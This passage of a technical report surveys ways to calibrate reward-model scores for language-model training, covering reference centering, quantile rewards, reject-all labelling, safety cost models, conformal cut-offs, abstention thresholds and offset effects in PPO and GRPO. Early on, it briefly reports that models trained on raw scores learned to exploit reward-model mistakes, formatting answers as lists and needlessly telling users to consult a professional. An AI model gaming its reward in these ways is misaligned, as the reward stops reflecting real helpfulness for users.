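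The logarithm comes from the usual training objective, which rewards high scores and penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(u/β), where u is the score used in training and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities for each prompt to sum to 1. If β = 1 and u is the log-probability that the response is good, the multiplier is the probability that the response is good.

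The new reward rises almost in a straight line below the reference and levels off above it. A response 3 points below the reference gets −3.05, one equal to it gets −0.69, and one 3 points above it gets −0.05. Raising the first response to the reference level therefore adds 2.36 to its new reward, while raising it another 3 points adds only 0.64.

The raw score has no such limit. Suppose one response beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another does so 99.9 percent of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10. Training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only about 1.01. If the reference is already good, people would see little difference between the two responses, and a reward model may not reliably tell them apart.

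#### Why the subtraction has to come first

A prompt offset doesn't change the ideal solution when training uses raw scores, because normalizing the probabilities for each prompt cancels it, but it matters when the scores pass through a nonlinear function such as the log-sigmoid. Without a reference, A's first two responses, which score 2.0 and 1.0, get rewards of −0.127 and −0.313, a gap of 0.186. If the reward model had added 3 points to both scores, they would still differ by 1 point, but the gap in rewards would be only 0.011, and training would favor the better response only weakly. Subtracting the reference before applying the log-sigmoid removes the added points.

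Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested each part separately for helpfulness. Subtracting the reference alone did not change the results, as the theory predicts, and applying the log-sigmoid alone made them worse. Doing both gave better results than raw scores at every distance from the starting model. The comparisons were judged by a prompted language model and by a larger reward model, which was trained on the same preference data as the reward model used in training.

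The transformed reward also reduced two shortcuts that emerged in training on raw scores: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. This fits the idea that limiting very high rewards reduces the benefit of exploiting a reward model's mistakes.

#### Choosing the reference

The reference determines what counts as good. For harmlessness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of the responses' scores. If the reference is too low, the transformed reward levels off while responses are still poor. If it is too high, the transformed reward stays almost linear, so the transformation has little effect.

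A reference also makes it easier to combine several reward models. Suppose one response beats the references for helpfulness and harmlessness 90 percent of the time each, while another beats them 45 and 99 percent of the time. Their raw scores have almost the same sum. If the two judgements are independent, the first response beats both references with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.45. Adding a response's transformed rewards is equivalent to multiplying its probabilities of beating each reference, so it favours the first response.

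### Ranking a response among the model's own responses

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, replace the score with its quantile among the responses that a reference model, usually the starting model, writes to the same prompt. They sample K reference responses and calculate

q(x, y) = (number that score lower + half the number that tie) / K.

Suppose five reference responses to prompt A score 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.5. A's best response scores 2.0, which is higher than four of them, so its quantile is 4/5 = 0.8. The second response scores 1.0, which is above one reference and tied with another. A tie counts as half, so its quantile is 1.5/5 = 0.3. The third scores 0.0, which is below all five, so its quantile is 0.

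Applying an increasing function to all the scores for a prompt, such as adding 3 or multiplying by 5, leaves the quantiles unchanged, even if each prompt has a different function. Quantiles therefore remove differences in spacing between prompts that subtracting a reference score would leave. They also discard the size of the gaps between scores, so a response that is barely better than the best reference gets the same quantile as one that is far better.

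#### What a quantile means

A quantile of 0.8 means that a response scores higher than about 80 percent of the responses this model usually writes to this prompt, but the response may still be bad. If the model nearly always fails at a hard proof, a wrong attempt can have a quantile of 0.8. On an easy question where every response is correct, one with clumsy wording may get 0.2. The quantile also depends on the reference model, so the same response would get a lower one if the developer switched to a better model.

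Balashankar and colleagues call this number a calibrated reward, but it does not measure agreement with an outside quantity. If a developer pools the reference model's own responses and keeps the top 30 percent by quantile, the filter keeps about 30 percent of the responses to each prompt, however good or bad they are. Pooled selection then works almost like selecting within each prompt, and probably has the same disadvantage as reference centering.

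#### Sampling cost

Balashankar and colleagues sampled 100 reference responses for each training prompt. At that rate, a developer with 10,000 prompts would have to generate and score a million responses before training begins, but could reuse them throughout. The quantile is also only an estimate. With K samples per prompt, the largest error for a prompt is at most √(log(2/δ) / 2K) with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95 percent confidence, this bound is 0.14 with 100 samples, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 738 samples. These are worst-case limits, so typical errors are smaller.

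#### Results in reinforcement learning

A quantile is better suited to reinforcement learning, where the aim is often to improve on the starting model's responses to every prompt. The average quantile of a new model's responses equals its win rate against the reference model, as scored by the reward model, so maximizing the quantile maximizes that win rate.

Balashankar and colleagues trained a language model on quantiles and compared it with other methods at similar distances from the starting model. Its win rate was higher for helpfulness and harmlessness, and about equal for summarization. They determined wins using scores from a larger reward model, which matched human preferences about 77 percent of the time.

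They also adapted the reward for best-of-n, where only the top response matters. They used exp(10q), which gives more weight to high quantiles, so moving from the 0.9 to the 1.0 quantile raises the reward far more than moving from 0.4 to 0.5. In best-of-four, this raised the win rate by up to 3 percent for helpfulness and up to 8 percent for summarization, compared with the best alternative. They could use the same function for every prompt because the reference model's quantiles are always spread evenly between 0 and 1.

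Without that extra step, training on quantiles performed about as well as GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt during training and compares them in a similar way. In that case, the main advantage of quantiles was that the responses could be sampled before training.

#### Training on one response at a time

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use quantiles to solve a different problem. In the ideal solution described above, the final probability of a response is

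π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the starting model, R is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. If Z(x) were known, a developer could calculate how much more or less likely each response should become and train the language model to match. But Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Direct preference optimization avoids it by comparing two responses to the same prompt, for which Z(x) cancels.

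Z(x) depends only on the distribution of rewards among the starting model's responses. Estimating it from samples can be hopeless because a few very high rewards dominate the sum. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate would need about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantiles have a known distribution, uniform between 0 and 1, so Z is the same for every prompt:

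Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,202. A response with a quantile of 0.8 should become 1.35 times as likely as it was (exp(8)/2,202). This factor is 0.07 at a quantile of 0.5 and 10 at 1.0. It reaches 1 at a quantile of about 0.77, so a response has to be well above the model's average before training makes it more likely.

Matrenok and colleagues call this learning from absolute rewards because training can use a single response rather than a pair. The signal is still relative in this report's sense, because it depends on how the response ranks among the starting model's responses to the same prompt.

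They tested the method on programming problems from LeetCode, where the reward was the share of tests that a solution passed. The starting model, with 8 billion parameters, passed 20.9 percent on average. Quantile training raised this to 32.7 percent, compared with 30.2 percent for direct preference optimization. The reported uncertainties are 1.0 and 1.4 points, respectively, so the lead is modest. A pass rate already has an absolute scale, which is lost when it is converted to a quantile. A solution that passes 20 percent of the tests for a hard problem can get the same quantile as one that passes 90 percent for an easy problem. Training on quantiles may help the model improve on hard problems, but quantiles would be a poor way to choose which solutions to keep.

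### Learning a correction for each prompt

Sampling reference responses for every new prompt takes a lot of compute, but a developer can instead train a model to predict the correction. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used their 64 sampled responses per prompt to train one model to predict the mean reference score and another to predict the standard deviation. Assuming the scores are normally distributed, they could then estimate any percentile from the prompt alone.

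A developer can also train the correction together with the reward model, as in *Removing Prompt-Template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine an offset shared by all of that prompt's scores, so the correction needs another training target, such as the mean score of the prompt's responses.

Correcting scores with the mean score as the target is a version of reference centering that takes less work but has the same weakness. It can't separate arbitrary offsets from real differences in quality without labels for how good the responses are.

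### Fitting probabilities to outcomes

Agnihotri and Kapoor use such labels in a reward for mathematics. They tested a decision model from FuturixAI, where they work. It is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and an extra output layer that gives probabilities for a set of possible answers. For the reward, they prompt the model twice with the question of whether a response's final answer is correct, reversing the order of the options the second time, and average the probabilities to reduce the effect of order.

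They then apply Platt scaling to the log-odds of the average probability p:

r = σ(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b), with a = 1.036 and b = −0.556.

Because the slope a is close to 1, the correction mostly lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount, changing a probability of 0.90 to 0.85 and 0.50 to 0.36. The ranking stays the same, so any comparability across prompts comes mainly from the model scoring every response on the same question.

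#### How many labels it needs

Agnihotri and Kapoor say that about a hundred labels are enough, but they used 1,024 to fit the reward for their training runs. Their tests on fixed data do support the smaller number. The decision model's average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, where lower is better, was 0.184 with 100 labels and 0.179 with 1,600. The preference-trained Skywork model scored 0.217 with 100 labels, only slightly better than the 0.249 from predicting the same probability for every answer. On benchmarks of preference pairs, though, the Skywork model usually did better than the decision model.

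The fit on mathematics problems also reduced calibration error in four other areas, but by different amounts. For code, the error fell only from 0.162 to 0.142, and refitting with 100 labelled coding answers reduced it to 0.090. A developer will therefore probably need to collect new labels when the type of prompt changes.

#### Whether calibration survives training

A reward can lose its calibration during reinforcement learning as the language model's responses change. To test this, Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the two parameters to answers from four other language models, kept them fixed, and used the reward to train Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. They checked all 25,600 answers from the 100 training steps against the correct solutions.

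The calibration error over these answers was 0.074. A judge that used ordinary next-word probabilities, with the same underlying language model and fitting procedure, had an error of 0.141. There was no sign that the language model had learned to exploit the decision model, since its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers throughout training. This was a fairly mild test, because training was short and accuracy on a separate set of problems rose only from 72.2 to 76.8 percent.

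Calibration was worse in a second experiment on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed. The predicted probability of a correct answer averaged 0.28, but only 17 percent of answers were correct. The same two parameters therefore made the reward slightly too low on the full set of problems and much too high on the hard ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting them on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. That might work for a run with only hard problems, but it would lower all the probabilities and make the reward even less accurate on the full set. A developer training on both would need a correction that also depends on the prompt's difficulty.

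The gain in accuracy does not show that calibration made the reward better for training. The calibrated reward was clearly informative, since training on it gave almost the same accuracy as training on the known solutions (76.9 percent), while random rewards gave 72.8 percent. But the less well-calibrated judge reached 75.5 percent, and with only one training run per reward, the 1.3-point difference between the judges could be chance. GRPO also subtracts the average reward of each prompt's responses, which removes most of the overall score level that calibration is meant to correct.

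## Thresholds for accepting, rejecting or refusing a response

Best-of-n always returns a response, even when all n are bad. If a language model cannot solve a hard mathematics problem, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 attempts still gives the user a wrong answer. With a score threshold, an application can instead refuse, try again or pass the question to a person when no response reaches the threshold. This works only if the threshold separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

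Taking more samples makes it more likely that a bad response passes. Suppose every response to a prompt is unacceptable, and each has a 2 percent chance of scoring above the cut-off. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of n passes is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2 percent for one sample, 15 percent for eight and 48 percent for 32. To keep the overall risk at 2 percent with 32 samples, the cut-off would have to be high enough that each response had only a 0.06 percent chance of passing.

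A reward model's errors on responses to the same prompt may not be independent. If an offset shared by all of those responses lifts their scores well above the cut-off, any bad response among them will pass, and raising the cut-off slightly won't prevent this.

On easier prompts, extra samples also raise the chance that at least one response is acceptable, and that response will usually score highest. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, argue that false acceptances still increase with the number of samples, n, when acceptable responses are rare and n is too small to find one reliably. In their experiment, best-of-n wrongly accepted 104 responses with one sample per prompt and 210 with 32, although the average quality of the chosen responses improved.

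### Letting annotators reject every response

Rho and Lee add an outside option to preference labelling, so an annotator comparing two responses can choose the first, the second or neither. They include the "neither" choices in training. Wang and colleagues had collected a similar label for invalid pairs but left it out of training.

They assume that the value of each option to the annotator is a score plus random noise, and that the annotator picks the option with the highest total. Rejecting everything always has a score of 0. Under a standard assumption about the noise, the probability of choosing response i out of J responses is

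P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / (1 + exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_J)),

and the probability of rejecting them all is 1 divided by the same denominator. The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), the contribution of the outside option. It follows that

rᵢ = log P(i) − log P(reject all),

so the score is the log-odds of choosing the response over rejecting everything. Training maximizes the log-probability of the annotators' choices. Each choice of response i contributes rᵢ − log(1 + Σ exp(rⱼ)), and each rejection contributes −log(1 + Σ exp(rⱼ)).

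A prompt offset now changes the loss, because it changes how often annotators should reject both responses.

| Scores of the two responses | Choose first | Choose second | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| −1.0 and −2.0 | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |

In both rows, annotators choose the first response 2.7 times as often as the second, so the two cases would look the same in ordinary comparison data. A score above 0 means that annotators who saw only that response would accept it more often than not.

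The formula also assumes that the noise is independent for each response. For a single response with a score of 0, the predicted rejection rate is one half. Adding a second response with a score of 0 lowers the predicted rate to a third, even if the second response is nearly a copy of the first. Real annotators would probably still reject both about half the time in that case. Rho and Lee consider the assumption a tolerable approximation, but it could distort the zero point when a language model writes very similar responses.

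### A separate zero for each prompt

The outside option sets the zero point at each prompt's standard of acceptability. Rho and Lee expect this standard to vary, since people may demand more from an answer to a factual question than from creative writing.

Suppose that, on a common scale of quality, a tax answer rates 4 and annotators accept anything above 3.5, while a poem rates 2 and they accept anything above 1. Measured from these cutoffs, the tax answer scores 0.5 and the poem scores 1.0. Both rightly pass a threshold of 0, but pooled selection would rank the poem higher despite its lower quality. The scores can be compared across prompts as measures of how likely annotators are to accept a response. This makes them suitable for deciding whether to show a response, but they don't put quality on an absolute scale.

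The zero also depends on how often rejections appear in the training data. If annotators reject both responses 80 percent of the time, a developer might want to resample the data so that rejections make up only half. Rho and Lee warn that this adds a constant to every response's score:

log(H₁/Q₁) − log(H₀/Q₀)

Here Q₁ and H₁ are a given response's shares of choices before and after resampling, and Q₀ and H₀ are the same shares for rejection. In this example, each response's share rises from 10 to 25 percent and the rejection share falls from 80 to 50 percent, so every score rises by 1.39. A response with a true score of −1, which annotators would accept only 27 percent of the time, now scores 0.39 and passes.

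Within-prompt accuracy would not reveal the error. Rho and Lee advise developers not to rebalance the data at all, although under their formula, subtracting 1.39 from every score should also work. They treat a high rejection rate as a sign that the language model itself needs improvement.

### Sampling until a response is good enough

With a meaningful zero, an application can stop sampling as soon as it has an acceptable response. Rho and Lee divide the sampling budget into batches:

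1. Write a batch of responses and score them.
2. Compare the best response so far with a threshold.
3. If it passes, return it and stop. Otherwise, write another batch.
4. If nothing has passed after the last batch, either refuse or return the best response anyway.

Two settings were tested. The fast setting keeps the threshold at 0. The strict setting raises it as the number of samples grows, to offset the higher risk of a false acceptance.

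To set the strict thresholds, they sampled 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and identified hard prompts, for which the reward model scored significantly fewer than 5 percent of responses above 0. They then pooled the scores from the hard prompts. If F(s) is the share of these scores at or below s, the threshold τ for N samples solves

F(τ)ᴺ = F(0).

With these thresholds, the best of N samples is no more likely to pass than a single sample would be at a threshold of 0. The thresholds were 0.26 for four samples, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32. A weakness of this method is that it uses the reward model's scores to identify hard prompts. If the model consistently overrates bad responses to a prompt, the prompt looks easy and has no effect on the thresholds.

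The test was narrow, using a language model with 270 million parameters, fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, to continue the openings of IMDB reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the annotator and rated each text from −1 to 1. The simulation added random noise before choosing one of the two texts or rejecting both.

| Method, with up to 32 samples | Unacceptable responses accepted | Acceptable responses rejected | Share of accepted responses that were acceptable |
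|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold of 0 | 210 | 74 | 88.0% |
| Two batches of 16, strict setting | 63 | 548 | 94.3% |
| Two batches of 16, fast setting | 225 | 73 | 87.0% |

The strict setting reduced false acceptances by 70 percent, but it rejected more than seven times as many acceptable responses. Much of the improvement probably came from the higher threshold rather than from sampling in batches, because the best-of-32 baseline used a threshold of 0. Only the fast setting saved time, reducing the average from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, or by over 22 percent, but it had slightly more false acceptances than the baseline.

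The simulation used a rejection score of 0 for every prompt, so it could not test whether the method learns different standards for different prompts. It is also unclear how consistently real annotators would use the option to reject everything.

### A boundary between harmful and harmless

A common zero is easier to set for safety, because a developer can write down what counts as harmful on any prompt. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) told annotators to mark a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The annotators also ranked responses to the same prompt, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness data. A higher cost means a more harmful response.

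For a pair in which response y₁ is more harmful than y₂, the loss of the cost model is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁·C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂·C(y₂)),

where C is the cost and s is +1 for a response marked harmful and −1 for one marked harmless. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above 0 and those of harmless responses below 0. Dai and colleagues interpret these terms as comparisons with an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which always has a cost of 0.

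If a harmful response has a cost of 1 and a harmless one has a cost of −1, the three terms add up to 0.75. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged but raises the total to 2.27, because the harmless response now has a positive cost. If annotators apply the 14 categories consistently, a cost of zero marks the same written standard for every prompt, unlike Rho and Lee's zero.

Dai and colleagues trained a language model in three rounds, with new data and a new cost model each time. The first cost model scored 95.6 percent of test responses on the correct side of zero. The figure was about 85 percent in the next two rounds, when the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. Accuracy at ranking pairs was 74 to 76 percent in all three rounds.

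During training, the algorithm maximized the helpfulness reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. It put more weight on cost when the average was too high and less when it was low enough. Dai and colleagues had first formulated the limit for each response, but that was too hard to enforce. An average can hide harmful responses, since nine with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8. Even so, the share of responses that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.1 to 2.5 percent over the three rounds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) reports that a stricter version of the constraint further reduced responses above the harm threshold, as measured by a trained cost model. Llama 2's developers also used a safety cut-off in training.

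Researchers disagree about whether the comparisons help. *Safe RLHF* reports that replacing the cost model with a plain safety classifier made the trained model less harmless. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues for a classifier, because comparisons raise the cost of the less safe response even when both responses are harmless. It adds that comparisons outnumber labels, since six responses form 15 pairs but have only six labels. It also says that the cost model can flag harmless responses containing terms such as "lock picking".

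The counting argument seems weak, because Dai and colleagues' loss includes both safety labels for every pair. Costs of −3 and −1 would also satisfy the comparison and both labels. However, a network that cannot fit all the comparisons and labels might still put some responses on the wrong side of zero to get the ranking right. A classifier may be enough for deciding whether to show a response, but training can also benefit from knowing which of two harmful responses is worse.

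### Choosing a cut-off from labelled examples

A learned zero does not guarantee any particular error rate. Conformal selection provides such a guarantee by choosing the cut-off from labelled examples. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, do this in four steps:

1. Define what makes a response acceptable, and label responses to a sample of prompts.
2. Use some of the labelled responses to train a model that predicts acceptability, and set the rest aside as a calibration set.
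3. For each new response, count the unacceptable calibration responses whose predicted score is at least as high. Add 1, then divide by the size of the calibration set plus 1. The result is the response's p-value.
4. Sort the m new responses by p-value and find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m. Accept the first k responses.

The developer chooses α, the highest false discovery rate they will tolerate. The false discovery rate is the average share of accepted responses that are unacceptable. Suppose α is 20 percent, the calibration set has 99 responses and there are five new responses.

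| New response | Unacceptable calibration responses scoring at least as high | p-value | Estimated share unacceptable if the cut-off is here |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Second | 2 | 0.03 | 7.5% |
| Third | 5 | 0.06 | 10% |
| Fourth | 29 | 0.30 | 37.5% |
| Fifth | 59 | 0.60 | 60% |

The last column is the p-value times the number of new responses, divided by the number accepted. For the third response, this is 0.06 × 5 / 3, or 10 percent. The procedure accepts the first three responses, because including the fourth would raise the estimate above 20 percent.

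The p-values depend only on how the new and calibration responses rank against each other, so conformal selection needs a ranking across prompts but no particular scale. The procedure uses the calibration labels to set the cut-off. A developer could rank responses by reward score, and the guarantee would hold even if the scores contained arbitrary prompt offsets. If offsets give many bad responses high scores, the same happens in the calibration set and the cut-off becomes stricter. With poor scores, the procedure accepts fewer good responses.

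Gui and colleagues tested the method on answers to trivia questions, counting an answer as acceptable if its wording was similar enough to a reference answer. The error rate, averaged over 500 repetitions, stayed at or below the target. With a 5 percent target, the method accepted about half of the acceptable answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. Trusting the language model's own estimate that its answer was correct led to more errors than the target allowed and accepted fewer of the acceptable answers.

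A few hundred labelled examples were enough for useful results. The method also controlled errors on computer-written chest X-ray reports, which counted as acceptable if at least 12 of 14 findings matched a radiologist's report.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new ones to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. Random samples from the same stream of prompts meet this condition. A change in the users, the language model or the definition of "acceptable" can violate it, much as the HelpSteer cut-offs failed to transfer to a second dataset.

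The calibration responses must also be generated and selected in the same way as the new ones. If an application uses best-of-32, the developer should generate 32 responses to each calibration prompt and label the one with the highest score. Labelling a random response instead would miss the extra false acceptances that this selection causes.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many repetitions, so the error rate in one batch of accepted responses can exceed α.

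### When an average hides failures

A cut-off can meet its overall error limit while failing on one kind of prompt. Suppose 90 percent of accepted answers are to easy questions and 10 percent are to hard ones, and that 2 percent of the easy-question answers and half of the hard-question answers are wrong. The overall error rate is 6.8 percent, below a limit of 10 percent. If hard questions later make up 30 percent of accepted answers, the overall error rate rises to 16.4 percent, even though the error rate for each kind of question hasn't changed.

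*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a related method on multiple-choice questions. After the researchers changed the mix of question types, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47 percent of trials.

The researchers therefore set separate thresholds for groups of questions, such as those of one difficulty within one subject. The system first checks an answer against the threshold for the question's most specific group. If that group has no reliable threshold, or the answer fails it, the system tries the threshold for a broader group. The researchers calibrate each broader threshold only on the questions that the narrower groups leave unanswered, because those tend to be harder.

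On the science benchmark ARC Challenge, two of the three language models had no violations in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark, one of these two models refused every question, and the other still slightly exceeded the error limit in its worst group.

Separate thresholds also need many more labels. If a 5 percent chance of failure is divided equally among five groups, each group's threshold must hold with 99 percent confidence. Showing that a group's error rate is below 10 percent would then require at least 44 accepted calibration answers, all of them correct. This is feasible for broad groups, such as hard science questions, but not for individual prompts. A developer must also know in advance which groups matter, because a threshold can still fail on a kind of prompt that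 nobody separated.

### Abstaining below a stated confidence

For questions with correct answers, a threshold can apply directly to the probability of being correct, which means the same thing for every question. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a threshold t in the prompt, with a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being correct exceeds t. In their tests, four leading models abstained more often as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

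*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that a language model's confidence affects whether it abstains. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and let it abstain, without telling it how confident it had to be to answer. It became more likely to answer than to abstain at a confidence of about 77 percent. In another model, Gemma 3 27B, altering internal activity associated with confidence changed the abstention rate from 66.5 percent at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0 percent at the highest.

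Following a stated confidence threshold is harder. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of Kumaran and colleagues' questions when the instructed threshold was 10 percent. Each question had four options, so a random guess had a 25 percent chance of being right, and a model following the rule should always have answered. Gemma rarely abstained at thresholds below 80 percent until the researchers reworded the instructions.

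Moon tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, their decisions barely changed with the threshold.

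Applying the threshold outside the model worked better. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it separately whether its answer was correct, and used labelled answers to convert that response into a probability of correctness. The system showed only answers whose probability exceeded the threshold.

| Threshold | Answered with the "I abstain" line | Answered with an external threshold | Accuracy with an external threshold |
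|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 89% |

The external threshold had a clear advantage at 0.5, but its benefit was uncertain at 0.75 and very small at 0.9. The benefit also depended on having labels from the same data. When Moon fitted the probabilities on one trivia dataset, TriviaQA, and used them on another, PopQA, the system did worse at 0.75 than if it had always abstained.

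Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, improved the external score by training a separate selector to predict whether an answer is correct. They used a language model with 14 billion parameters and averaged the results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On TriviaQA, compared with the original model's calibrated confidence, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and lowered the share of wrong answers among those shown from 23.0 to 14.5 percent.

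Most of the extra answers came at the higher threshold, where the original method had answered only two of 2,000 questions. Fitting a new probability curve to the original score with the same training labels gave no such improvement, so the gain came from a better ranking of answers. The selector also beat the original method on a second dataset, NQ-Open, but 43 percent of the answers it showed there were wrong, and always abstaining would have scored higher.

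Terven and colleagues also tried to use reinforcement learning to teach the language model itself to abstain. The reward was 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where t is the threshold. None of the variations they tested produced a reliable improvement. One difficulty is that when the model abstains in none of the sampled responses to a question, raising t lowers every reward by the same amount, so t cancels out when the training algorithm compares them.

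## Reinforcement learning that discards the level of the score

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses the same comparison that cancelled Terven and colleagues' threshold. Most of the algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which make each sampled response more or less likely according to its advantage, a signed number that sets the direction and strength of the change. In the simplest method, the advantage is the score itself.

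### Why an offset cancels on average

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the language model writes response y to prompt x. The average update for the prompt is

Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y | x),

where the sum runs over all possible responses and ∇π(y | x) is the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises the probability of y fastest. A prompt offset c(x) adds

Σ c(x) ∇π(y | x) = c(x) ∇ Σ π(y | x) = c(x) ∇1 = 0.

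The extra term is zero because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. For the same reason, an algorithm can subtract a baseline, which is any amount that depends only on the prompt, without changing the average update.

Suppose prompt A's three responses score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, and the language model writes them with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. If each response has its own parameter (its log-probability before normalization), the average update to that parameter is the response's probability times the difference between its score and the average score of 1.3. The updates are 0.35, −0.09 and −0.26. Adding 3 to every score also adds 3 to the average, so the updates stay the same.

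The offset does change individual updates. The scores become 5.0, 4.0 and 3.0, so the algorithm raises the probability of whichever response it samples, even the worst one. The average update is still correct because better responses get a stronger push, but the updates are much noisier. With one sampled response per update, the variance is 0.80 on the original scores and 10.06 with the offset. Subtracting the average score as a baseline reduces it to 0.25 in both cases. Offsets therefore matter little if the algorithm has a good baseline for each prompt.

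### Where an offset can still matter in PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the default algorithm for training on human preferences, gets its baseline from a second network called the critic, which learns to predict the score. In the simplest case, the advantage is r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) is the critic's prediction for the prompt. If the reward model adds 3 points to the score of every response to a prompt but the critic's prediction rises by only 2, the remaining point is added to every advantage for that prompt.

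*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls an algorithm invariant if two reward functions that differ only by an offset for each prompt produce identical updates on the same prompts and responses. The paper proves that PPO is not invariant when the critic starts with the same predictions under both reward functions. The proof considers a single sample and assumes that the critic and the language model have separate parameters. A critic that had fully learned the offset would remove it, so the result describes training with an imperfect critic.

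PPO gives a separate advantage to each token, which is a word or part of a word. Wu and colleagues prove that when the critic misses an offset, the offset's effect on the advantage shrinks by a constant factor with each token back from the end of the response. With a factor of 0.95, an offset of 3 adds 3 to the last token's advantage, 1.08 to the advantage 20 tokens earlier and 0.02 to the advantage 100 tokens earlier.

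This can bias the average update as well as make it noisier. At any point in a response, a token that ends it receives the whole offset, while a token that continues it receives a smaller share. A positive offset that the critic's estimates don't include therefore favours shorter responses, and a negative one favours longer ones. With a factor of 1, every token would receive the same amount and the offset would again cancel on average.

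Clipping can also stop offsets from cancelling. PPO limits how much a token's probability can change in one round of updates. Suppose the limit is 20 percent and a token has already become 30 percent more likely. If its advantage is 0.5, PPO stops raising its probability, but if an offset that wasn't removed changes the advantage to −0.5, PPO lowers the probability at full strength. Some implementations also clip the scores. With a cap of 3.0, prompt B's two best responses, which score 4.5 and 3.5 after the offset, would get the same reward.

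Normalizing over a batch can also leave offsets in the advantages. REINFORCE++, a 2025 algorithm, normalizes advantages across the batch instead of within each prompt. Suppose a batch contains responses to prompt A that score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, and responses to prompt B that score 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Subtracting the batch mean of 2.25 gives all of A's responses negative advantages and all of B's positive ones, so training discourages A's best response and encourages B's worst. This mostly averages out over many batches, but it adds noise and changes which updates PPO-style clipping stops. An algorithm can avoid the problem by subtracting each prompt's mean first and using the batch only to set the scale.

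### Methods that use only the difference between two scores

P3O, a pairwise method from Wu and colleagues, has no critic. It samples two responses to each prompt and multiplies the update by the difference between their scores, r₁ − r₂, which cancels any offset shared by all responses to that prompt. Wu and colleagues prove that P3O is invariant to such offsets, and that direct preference optimization (DPO) is too when the reward model labels newly written pairs. In that version of DPO, the first response is labeled the winner with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), so an offset does not affect the labels.

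Wu and colleagues compared P3O, PPO and DPO on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. P3O's responses beat PPO's in 57.0 percent of comparisons and DPO's in 54.6 percent. They did not test how much PPO's lack of invariance matters, since none of their experiments adds an offset to the reward. DPO is also invariant, so invariance cannot explain P3O's lead over it. The lead over PPO could come from P3O's lack of a critic, from treating the whole response as one action, or from other differences between the algorithms.

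### What GRPO keeps

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024, replaces the critic with a group of responses to the same prompt. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Three groups of four responses show what this formula discards.

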